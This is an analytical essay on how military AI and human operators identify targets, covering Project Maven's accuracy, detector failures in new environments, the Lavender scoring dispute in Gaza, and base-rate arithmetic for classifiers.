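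People at the corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (2024). Experts told the reporter, Katrina Manson, that Maven's figure could drop to 30% when the image contained snow or cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object. The comparison is for identifying tanks, not people, and doesn't include a false-alarm rate. But Manson later told The Wire China, in an interview about her 2026 book on the project, that the developers had struggled to say whether their algorithms were better or worse than humans, partly because they had no human baseline. The 84% may therefore come from a local test and not from a standard that the whole project used.

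Earlier figures are even harder to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first version identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had started to help. Both figures could be true if "accuracy" in the first report means recall, the share of real objects that the software finds. If 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around bushes, its recall is 80% and 56% of its boxes are wrong.

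The book's clearest evidence is that Maven became less accurate in new environments. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite pictures, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the suppliers retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but this took time, and an army most wants its software to work in the opening days of a war.

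Retraining didn't eliminate Maven's false alarms. Long after the software reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. That is a thousand in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, and someone has to dismiss each one or risk acting on it.

People miss things too. In one case in the book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him, but Maven detected him in under a second when the team later ran it on the same video. During a raid, Maven also picked out a person in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These hand-picked successes can't show how often the software succeeds, but they do show why a unit might want it despite mediocre precision, because it can search every part of every frame and a human can check what it finds. The developers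 similarly told Manson that a direct comparison with people was unfair because algorithms search areas that no human team could cover.

All these numbers are old by the standards of the field. Bloomberg reports that the platform went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in its first ten months of supporting Ukraine, and there seems to be no public accuracy figure for the models used over Iran in 2026. On current work, Manson says that the US military has gathered huge amounts of imagery of Chinese ships since 2023, and that its software can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy is still lower than anyone wants, and on a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones she investigated.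 That task is harder than the one most Ukrainian onboard software performs, because there a pilot has already picked the target.

### A field test with three people and two fake rifles

*Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations* (Clark, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives details that the Maven figures lack. It describes a small test of SPOTR, a commercial program, for use by special operations teams. The test team flew a small drone over a scout camp in Virginia, where three people walked about, two of them carrying fake M4 rifles. The drone hovered at increasing heights while the team counted how many people the software found.

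| Distance from drone | Gravel field | Brush and trees | Grass and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 25 m | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 30 m | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 35 m | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 40 m | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With only three people in the test, missing one changes the result by 33 percentage points, so the exact percentages mean little. Detection still clearly fell with distance. The software found everyone at close range but almost nobody at 40 metres, far short of the project's target of detecting 90% of people at 300 metres. It found both rifles from a height of 10 metres and neither from above 15 metres, while the target for weapon detection was 200 metres. People would presumably hear the drone before it was close enough to check them for a rifle.

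The thesis also shows why a simulation can't replace a field test. On a computer-generated landscape, one version of the same software detected people reliably out to 60 metres. In another simulated scene, it found none of six weapons, and in a third it found two of up to 13 and categorised neither correctly. Clark blames this partly on the simulated wide-angle camera and partly on the software having learned from real pictures rather than computer graphics.

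Detectors and cameras have improved since then. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed a person on a trail from 117 metres with a 4K camera, which records about four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition. They used the standard detector YOLO11n, which had not been trained on footage from that site or camera. In the best set-up, the walker was among its 16 highest-scoring detections in 92% of frames. The distance was much greater than in Clark's test, but the measure is more lenient because the other 15 detections can all be wrong.

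### Unfamiliar places and unfamiliar objects

The collapse in Maven's accuracy in the Philippines and Ukraine is an example of domain shift. A detector learns whatever separates the marked objects from the rest of its training images, and that can include the background. A dark shape may be a good sign of a person on pale sand in Afghanistan but a poor one in a forest. Because the detector's constants stay fixed after training, its accuracy can fall when the surroundings change, even if nothing in the software is broken.

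Benchmarks can hide this problem when the test images come from the same flights as the training images. Frames that a drone takes a few seconds apart are nearly identical, so a model can score well by memorizing the scene. Venkat and Anjali grouped the recordings in HIT-UAV, a thermal image set, into 39 blocks and found that every block appeared in both the training and test images. Their own small detector found 32.7% of people on the published test, but 12.3% when they held back whole blocks so that the test contained only recordings not used in training. They describe the comparison as exploratory because they had tuned one setting on some of the test frames, but the tuning alone is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. In one release of HERIDAL, a set of mountain search images, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

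The software can fail in a similar way on rare objects, even when the location hasn't changed. *Point, click, destroy* notes that training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and there may not be that many pictures of a launcher the enemy introduced last month. Cars dominate VisDrone, so a model trained on it gets far less practice with scarce classes such as three-wheelers. In Ukraine the algorithms couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The visual difference is small, but missing it can lead a crew to waste a missile on a wreck.

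Armies use decoys to exploit the same weakness deliberately. A good inflatable tank has the features that a detector has learned to look for, so a detector that is better at recognising the shape of a tank may label the decoy more confidently. The decommissioned tank in the 2020 exercise was in effect a decoy, because the software and the soldiers correctly identified it as a tank but it posed no threat. Public measurements of how often decoys fool drone software are hard to find, probably because both sides in a war want to keep them secret.

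### People who are hidden, still or seen from above

In Clark's test, brush and shadow impaired detection more than distance did. At 20 metres the software found people standing in open grass, but it began to miss them when they stepped into scrub. Occlusion hides parts of the outline, and the parts that remain may not resemble anything in the training set.

Looking for long enough from several positions can help find people hidden by leaves. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier drone that combined thermal images from along its flight path, which blurred the leaves in the foreground and kept the warm body behind them sharp. It found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 field experiments, with one false alert. However, the drone flew slowly, at about one metre per second and a height of about 35 metres, and the people had to keep still and be warmer than the forest floor.

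Keeping still makes a person hard to detect in ordinary colour video. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person lying or standing motionless in earth-coloured clothes, from heights of 30 to 117 metres, and tested two detectors on the footage. At best, the person was among a detector's top 16 detections in 7.5% of frames, and in some clips the rate was zero. The study used only one person at one site, so these rates may not hold generally. But the result fits with models of human observers, which assume that people need only two-thirds as much detail to detect a moving target as a still one. The difficulty of detecting still people is a problem for surveillance because a hiding soldier will keep still and so be much harder to detect than a farmer who is walking about with no reason to hide.

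Viewing angle changes how much of a target is visible. From directly overhead, only a standing man's head and shoulders can be seen, an area of perhaps 0.5 by 0.3 metres. If he is treated as 0.4 metres across, the chance of recognising him at 10 centimetres per pixel falls from 45% to 11% under Johnson's equation. Ships are an extreme case. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1972 study in which the ratio of a ship's visible dimensions varied from 1.2 to 14.6 with the angle, and a side view was much more informative than a view of the bow.

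At night, drones mostly use thermal cameras, and test results with these vary a lot. Venkat and Anjali's standard detector found 54.5% of the people in thermal recordings it had not trained on, with about one false alarm every seven frames. Clark's team did not get to test its software at night.

A 2004 model of human observers shows how much a small change in thermal contrast can matter. For a moderately cluttered scene, it gives the number of line pairs for a 50% chance of detection as

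N50 = 6 / ΔT² + 0.75,

where ΔT is the thermal contrast in degrees, combining the target's difference from the background with the variation across the target itself. At a contrast of 3 degrees, N50 is 1.4, and an observer with 3.75 line pairs has a 99% chance of detecting the man. If a thermal cloak or a warm evening reduces the contrast to 1 degree, N50 rises to 6.75 and the chance falls to 14%. The camera, the distance and the man are all the same.

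### Confidence scores in a new place

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that about 70% of the boxes with a score of 0.7 are correct. If only 40% of those boxes are correct, the detector is overconfident. Developers can adjust the scores after training by comparing them with results on a separate set of images, but the adjustment is only known to work for images like those.

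Venkat and Anjali measured a related problem that a crew would notice sooner, which is that a detector can exceed its intended false alarm rate at new locations. They divided mountain search images from 15 locations into three groups, with all images from a location in the same group. For each group, they trained YOLO11n on images from other locations and used one further location to set the threshold for 0.5 false alarms per frame. They then tested the detector on the group without changing the threshold. Over all 15 locations, it found 45% of the people and produced 0.87 false alarms per frame, or 1.7 times the target. In an earlier run with the same method, it produced 3.4 times the target. Their own smaller detector produced 4.5 times the target.

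This is probably because the score reflects how closely something resembles the people in the training images. A new mountainside may have pale, upright rocks that look more like a person than anything at the old location did, and these rocks get high scores. An operator who had learned to trust boxes above 0.4 in one valley would mistake many more rocks for people in the next. At thirty frames a second, 0.87 false boxes per frame is 26 a second, although many of these would be repeated detections of the same few rocks.

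Adding a second model can help somewhat. When the researchers sent the 16 best image patches from each frame to a larger model on the ground, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. The average number of false alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, but it rose at some locations, and the overall difference could be due to chance. Like the first model, the larger one was trained only on images from other locations, so it may have misclassified some of the same rocks.

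### What a benchmark score leaves out

A commander needs to know what an accuracy figure measures before using it. For example, Flock Safety says that its fixed number-plate cameras read over 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) reports that in Roseville, California, the software had misread the plate in 71% of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and felonies.

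The two figures are compatible. If each character has a 96% chance of being right and the errors are independent, about a quarter of seven-character plates will contain a mistake. Mistakes are also more common among alerts than among all readings, because a correct reading of an innocent driver's plate triggers no alert, while a misreading that matches a stolen car's plate does. Flock adds that Roseville had older cameras and had mounted them higher and further from the road than the company recommends. That is a fair defence of the product, but the errors still affect drivers. The system flagged one man's car at least six times because it read a 9 as an 8.

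Drone benchmarks count boxes in separate frames, but a crew needs to know how many people it will overlook in an hour's flight and how many false alarms it will have to stop and check. If the software misses the same man in a hundred consecutive frames, the benchmark counts a hundred errors, although the crew has overlooked only one person. Missing a hundred men for one frame each also counts as a hundred errors, but it might not matter to the crew at all. Mean average precision (mAP) also averages over every confidence threshold, so it doesn't show how the software performs at the one threshold the crew uses.

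Venkat and Anjali describe earlier work by Manzini and Murphy, whose detector had 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the HERIDAL benchmark. When Manzini and Murphy ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing hiker, it gave no useful lead. It missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. Unlike the benchmark, the search footage had slanting views, dense trees and a mixture of image types.

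A test with the unit's own camera, at the height and in the season it expects to fly, would be a better guide, provided the threshold is fixed beforehand. Even that test would cover only detection and recognition, not allegiance. The share of a crew's hostile identifications that are correct also depends on how many of the people present are hostile.

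## How operators judge who is friendly, hostile or neutral

Crews can rarely see a person's allegiance, so they infer it from cues such as what people carry, where they came from and whom they phone. A cue is useful only to the extent that it is more common among fighters than among other people in the area. Digging beside a road at dusk is strong evidence of a bomb if nobody else digs there, but weak evidence in a district where farmers clear their ditches in the evening. Crews therefore need someone who knows the district to judge whether the digging they see on camera is unusual.

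### Transponders and friendly-force tracking

The most direct cue is a radio signal. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system transmits a coded query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft automatically sends back the right code. A correct reply is very good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence doesn't reliably indicate an enemy, because the aircraft could be civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, or the equipment that sent the query could be faulty. In friendly-force tracking, ships, aircraft and some ground units broadcast their positions over a data link, so that they appear on each other's maps.

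In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's IFF system had been malfunctioning for weeks, that the strike group had done almost nothing about it, and that Link 16, the data link between the ships and the jets, had regular outages. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a landing helicopter reduced the ship's radar coverage that day and that the radar on an early-warning aircraft failed. The returning jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". The two aviators ejected just before the missile hit.

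Forces still mistakenly target friendly aircraft. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Neither account explains what the identification equipment showed.

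Airliners also carry transponders, so they can identify themselves as neutral, but a farmer with a pickup truck has no such device. A transponder helps only if the crew receiving the signal believes it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

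### Clothes, weapons and movement

Uniforms are meant to show allegiance and often do at close range, but from several kilometres away a drone camera may show only that a man's clothes are dark. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers wear coloured tape because their camouflage can look alike, but an infrared camera doesn't record the tape's colour. Police officers, guards and rescue workers also wear uniforms, while insurgents mostly don't.

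An apparent weapon does not prove that someone is hostile, because farmers and shopkeepers in many rural areas keep rifles, and the object may not be a weapon at all. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, lawyers and observers of the war in Afghanistan. In one case, a journalist on patrol with US soldiers saw them shoot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans used such cans for water and petrol, and insurgents made bombs out of them. The man had no weapon or bomb-making materials. According to the journalist, the soldiers then asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, but their superiors refused.

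Movement can suggest a purpose, but frightened people and fighters often move in the same way. Gaston reports that soldiers on night raids shot people who ran from their homes, because they considered running a tactical manoeuvre. A speeding car at a checkpoint may contain a suicide bomber, but a US commander told Gaston about one that was carrying a pregnant woman to hospital. Soldiers also shot farmers digging irrigation ditches, mistaking them for men burying bombs.

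### Places, contacts and records

Location is a weak cue when people have no choice about where they are. Someone who lives beside a road where bombs go off will be near it every day. A location taken from a phone may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that neither phone masts nor a phone's GPS data can reliably place a particular person in a particular building.

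Phone data can also lead analysts to undercount civilians. A soldier told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, how his unit had estimated the number of civilians in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the unit could refer the building to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb it. This method missed children without phones and adults whose phone batteries were flat.

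A person's contacts can suggest that he is a fighter, because fighters work together, but fighters also have contact with civilians such as relatives, doctors and taxi drivers. In the fictional case from Airwars, about 30% of the suspect's Facebook contacts belong to the opposing army and he has called its members six times in two weeks, but a barber in a garrison town might have a similar record.

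Intercepted calls are the most direct evidence of people's allegiance, provided the listener understands them. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, a source told the Washington Post, and the Israeli software could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit found that some of the Israeli military's Arabic-language tools misinterpreted slang. A phone may also have a new owner, so the speaker may not be the person operators expect.

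Operators watch a place for a long time to learn its normal routine, or pattern of life, which can put a single odd event into context. If men dig at the same spot every spring, the crew has less reason to suspect a bomb. But a week of watching can miss a monthly market, and war disrupts everybody's routine. In the Airwars story, software flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks keep arriving there, but trucks delivering food would be just as unusual.

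Earlier intelligence may be the best evidence available, since it can include documents and informants, which cameras cannot replace, but it goes out of date. The Washington Post reports that Israeli soldiers used face recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with stored pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether the men were still active members.

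Operators usually combine several cues, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A man who grew up in a village near an insurgent base will probably know insurgents, telephone some of them and drive past the base. An analyst could list these as separate suspicious facts, although they all follow from where he grew up.

### Why friends are easier to confirm

Friendly forces want their own side to recognise them, and many have equipment for this. Enemies try to hide, and most neutral people don't know that anyone is trying to classify them. A crew can therefore confirm a friend with one signal, but needs evidence of what a person has done or which group he belongs to before labelling him hostile.

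The neutral label formally requires evidence too, but operators can rarely prove that someone has no part in the war, because fighters also do everyday things like eating supper and mending water pipes. Operators therefore often apply the label to anyone who has done nothing suspicious while the drone was overhead. The label is then a guess, but it is consistent with the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

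Filling the gap by elimination is more dangerous. An operator who learns that no friendly patrol is in the valley may conclude that the men by the truck must be hostile. But if five insurgents and 400 villagers live there, ruling out a friendly patrol still leaves all 405 as possibilities.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Under American rules, a person outside any declared hostile force can become a target because of what they do. *Rules of Engagement* defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they are authorised to protect, including force used directly to impede their mission. Operators can often see such an act, such as a man firing at a patrol. Hostile intent, the threat of imminent force, is harder to judge because the operator has to predict what someone is about to do. Troops at any level may make that judgement, based on the facts they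 know at the time.

A French commander gave Gaston the example of a shepherd who talks on his phone as a convoy leaves its base. The commander was sure that the shepherd was reporting the convoy's position, but would not have ordered anyone to shoot him. He thought many other international forces in Afghanistan would have fired. A former senior US commander had no doubt that a woman who shines a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night is showing hostile intent, because the light would reveal them to the enemy. Shining a light is also a very natural way for her to react to a break-in.

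The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) argues that the American rule is too vague, because it gives troops little help in deciding what "imminent" means, and too broad, because it sets no outer time limit. NATO's rules were narrower. Gaston found that many European soldiers, unsure where the limits lay, were also more cautious because they feared prosecution at home. A British soldier told her that a narrow right of self-defence meant a much higher risk of men "going home in bodybags".

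The clinic counts 2,050 civilians killed in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013 during air strikes, searches and night raids, and the protection of checkpoints and convoys, all of which often depend on judging hostile intent. That was about 70% of civilian deaths caused by international forces and their Afghan allies. Air strikes killed 1,513 of the 2,050. These totals are an upper limit on deaths from misread intent, since they include bystanders killed when troops had correctly identified a target, and no public figures count those deaths separately. But Gaston cites a US Defense Department study that ranked misread intent among the main reasons troops killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan, so the problem was probably large.

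A drone crew ought to be more patient than a soldier at a checkpoint because it is not in danger itself. However, US forces are also allowed to use force to defend other US troops nearby, and the crew may be listening to a patrol that thinks it is about to be ambushed. If the patrol's leader is convinced that a group of men by a truck are planting a bomb, the crew will find it difficult to keep classifying them as unknown.

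### "Military-aged males" and signature strikes

From drone video, operators can infer only a few things about a stranger, including sex and approximate age. They often report a "military-aged male", meaning a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight. The term puts the word "military" into the report, although it describes only sex and apparent age. It fits any male of that age, including farmers, teachers and patients, or about a quarter of the population in many countries.

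The dispute over the term is mostly about signature strikes, in which the attacker doesn't know the names of the people on the ground but targets them because their behaviour matches a pattern, or signature, that the attacker associates with militants. The practice can reasonably be defended on the grounds that armies have always fired at soldiers whose names they didn't know, and that an armed group without uniforms would be almost impossible to fight if every member had to be named first. Whether a signature strike is lawful and accurate depends on the signature. Almost anyone would accept firing mortars at a base as an adequate signature, but men with rifles in a truck might be civilians going to a wedding.

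Critics say that US signatures in Pakistan were far too loose. A column in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, claimed in April 2026 that the Obama administration had considered any military-aged male a legitimate target. The New York Times had made a narrower claim in 2012, reporting that officials in effect counted all military-aged males killed in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. The US government denied this in a 2016 summary of its strikes outside war zones, stating that men of military age could be non-combatants and that it did not consider all of those near a target to be combatants.

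Choosing targets by age and sex would be worse than counting the dead that way, but the counting rule would also affect accuracy. If a crew mistook a farmer for a fighter, the official record would list a dead combatant, and neither the crew nor its commanders would learn of the mistake. The signatures used to choose targets remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much those choices depended on age and sex.

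### How a crew settles on a label

Several people usually decide together how to label someone on screen, and the order in which they speak can affect the result. The sensor operator, who steers the camera, is often the first to describe the scene. If the operator says "possible weapon", everyone else starts looking at the person's hands, and a shovel seen from 5 kilometres away looks enough like a rifle for them to keep suspecting one. If the operator had first said "they're digging a drain", they might have taken the same object for a shovel.

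The label can then lose its uncertainty as it passes through radio calls and chat messages. An analyst might type "possible weapon", someone summarises it for the commander as "one of them is armed", and the next message describes "armed men digging by the road". Nobody has lied or seen anything new, but people keep messages brief for a busy commander and can drop words like "possible" when they do.

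Repetition can also make a possibility seem confirmed. Suppose the commander initially puts the chance that the man is armed at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent sighting multiplies the odds by four. One sighting makes the odds even, or 50%, and a second makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second observer only read the first one's message and agreed with it, the chance is still about 50%, even though the chat log now contains two reports of a weapon.

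Analysts at another base can give an independent second opinion, particularly if they watch the video before reading the crew's description. They may reasonably disagree with the crew, because they can replay the recording while the crew is busy with the live picture, but may not hear the radio calls from troops on the ground. A commander who sees only the latest line of the chat might not know that they disagreed. Before a US strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, analysts and a drone crew disagreed about whether children were present.

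The Gettysburg case shows how a team can miss evidence that some of its members have. The shift in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know that the IFF system was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). They therefore read more into an "unknown" contact than they should have. Navy investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The Aviationist reports that the team also did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return.

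Janes reports that the Navy partly blamed the incident on a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, its term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think something is wrong. The ship and the carrier's aircraft had also had fewer chances than expected to train together, according to Task & Purpose. A warship that expects incoming missiles has much less time to decide than most drone crews, so the case is a better guide to a crew under attack than to one on a long watch. A faulty system could mislead either crew if nobody mentions the fault at the handover.

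The source of a judgement can get lost as it is passed on, just as the word "possible" can. According to the Washington Post, Israeli intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, although an individual analyst could click through to the underlying information. A former senior official said that everything "was treated as the same", and doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew the difference.

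### Scoring people from data

Software can also classify people before any drone has seen them, by scoring each person on phone records, contacts and other data. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made public that April. The investigation was based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

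Human Rights Watch believes that an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described Lavender or a closely related tool in a 2023 presentation. The tool in the presentation used positive unlabelled learning, in which developers start with a list of known or suspected militants, the "positives", and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm identifies features that are more common on the list than off it, and ranks the other people by how closely they resemble those on the list.

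Human Rights Watch says the method relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". Developers in other fields use the same approach when they have few confirmed examples, so the criticism is a little harsh as a judgement of the mathematics, but it fits this use. The data include unlabelled people but no confirmed civilians, so developers can't work out how often the system wrongly flags civilians without investigating some of the people it picks.

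Errors in the original list also spread to new classifications. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. Lavender would then have learned to associate the communications of civil servants or rescue workers with militants. Other sources said it wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

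Some of the features would also have become less useful during the war. A book by Unit 8200's commander lists frequent changes of phone or address as signs that could raise a person's score, and Washington Post sources say Lavender used such signs. After Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, changing address became normal, and people also lost phones or passed them to relatives. This resembles the domain shift that affected Maven in snow. It is not publicly known whether the developers adjusted the scores for it.

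People decided how high a score had to be for someone to count as a target. One of +972's sources, a senior officer identified as B., said that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in more police and civil defence workers. The reported 10% error rate comes from a check that, according to the sources, officers made on a random sample of several hundred people picked by Lavender, which found that it was right about 90% of them. That rate would not necessarily hold at a lower threshold. It is also somewhat unclear what the officers were checking, because +972 describes it first as affiliation with Hamas and later as membership of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without belonging to the military wing.

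### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects most of this. In a statement it updated in October 2026, it says the claims that its tools select targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike unlawfully, are "completely false". The Washington Post's investigation, which drew on information from more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts.

| | +972 Magazine | Washington Post, in the NZ Herald | IDF |
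|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating from 1 to 100 for almost everyone in Gaza | A percentage score and lists of potential militants | Cross-referenced intelligence from a database, which is not a list of people to attack |
| Time for human review | About 20 seconds per target, according to B. | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
| What people checked | Early in the war, only that the target was male | One piece of human intelligence instead of the earlier two; sometimes only that the target was male, or nothing | An analyst examines the evidence independently and an authorised officer approves the target |

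In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of seconds-long review "likely incorrect", a stronger claim than the Washington Post investigation they cite can support. The Post's range starts at three minutes, which conflicts with B.'s 20 seconds, but it also covers targets from Gospel, a system that suggests buildings. The same article describes soldiers who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. The footnote's other point, that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders accepted, is sound, and +972's account of the shifting threshold supports it.

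The IDF's statement mostly describes rules, which don't prove what officers did in October 2023. The rules bar analysts from relying on Lavender alone, so the reported practice would violate them. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that the accounts are compatible because the military describes how the tools should work, while the unnamed sources describe how officers used them under pressure. This seems plausible given the evidence he cites, which is that the bombing reached 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, while by his estimate perhaps ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at any one time.

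The arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, and many of the targets were probably sites that analysts had approved before the war. It also covers the wrong period for Lavender, since +972's sources say that officers got general approval to adopt its lists only about two weeks into the war. Cox, a former US military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott that lawyers don't have to review every target file and that accounts from unnamed sources call for much more caution.

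Cox has a point about the sources. Most are anonymous in both investigations, and some may have spoken to both outlets. +972's sources also disagree on dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the others say the general approval came.

It is reasonably well established that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about individuals in Gaza, and that the formal procedure requires a human decision. Two investigations provide good evidence that it produces scores, and the 2023 presentation describes a very similar tool. Both investigations also reported that officers reduced their checks early in the war, which the military denies. Nobody outside the military knows how long a review typically takes or how many people were killed on Lavender's recommendation, because no independent party has examined the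 system or its records.

The length of the review also matters less than whether it could catch the likely mistakes. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or an older brother. Listening for a male voice would catch the mistake if the phone had gone to his wife, but not if it had gone to his brother, however long the analyst listened.

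## Why an accurate classifier can be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose everyone a drone crew watches gets a score for how much they look like a fighter. The score may come from software such as Lavender or be only an operator's impression. Fighters score higher on average, but a farmer with a shovel can outscore a fighter eating lunch, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse this problem. It grew out of military research on detecting aircraft by radar (McClelland, 2011, *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*). The theory treats the classifier's scores for fighters and civilians as two overlapping bell curves. The classifier's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

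Testers can calculate d′ from the hit rate (the share of fighters flagged) and the false alarm rate (the share of civilians flagged):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A classifier that flags 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians has a d′ of 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

If the crew raises the threshold by 0.7 standard deviations, false alarms fall from 10% of civilians to 2.4%, but the classifier flags only 72% of fighters. Lowering it by the same amount raises hits to 98% and false alarms to 28%. The value of d′ is 2.56 in all three cases. To reduce both errors at once, the crew needs evidence that moves the curves further apart, perhaps by flying lower or waiting for a better angle. With a d′ of 3.5 and the threshold halfway between the averages, the classifier would flag 96% of fighters and 4% of civilians.

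A single accuracy figure depends on both sensitivity and threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people in a memory test that contains equal numbers of old and new faces. One correctly labels 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other correctly labels 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. The second person scores lower, but both have the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 2) and differ only in how readily they say "old". If the test had contained only old faces, the second person would have scored higher.

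### Ten fighters among a thousand people

Suppose a crew watches 1,000 people, of whom 10 are fighters, and uses a classifier that correctly identifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. It flags 9 of the 10 fighters. It also flags 10% of the 990 civilians, which is 99 people. Of the 108 people it flags, only about 8% are fighters.

If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same classifier would flag 450 fighters and 50 civilians, and 90% of its flags would be correct. This percentage differs only because the base rate, the share of people who are fighters, has changed.

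The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = odds before the flag × (hit rate / false alarm rate)

This classifier flags 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians, so a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 90 / 10 = 9. If there are 10 fighters and 990 civilians in view, a flag raises those odds from 1:99 to 1:11. With equal numbers of each, it raises them from 1:1 to 9:1. If fewer than a tenth of the people in view are fighters, most of those flagged will be civilians.

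The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced an extreme version of this problem in 2012, when it tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The agency's slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe an algorithm that learned from seven phone identities linked to known couriers and then scored about 55 million others seen in Pakistan. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, its false alarm rate was 0.18%. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that this amounts to about 99,000 false positives. More training data reduced the rate to 0.008%, or 4,400 phones. If there had been, for illustration, 1,000 couriers, the improved algorithm would have caught 500 and been wrong about 90% of the phones it flagged.

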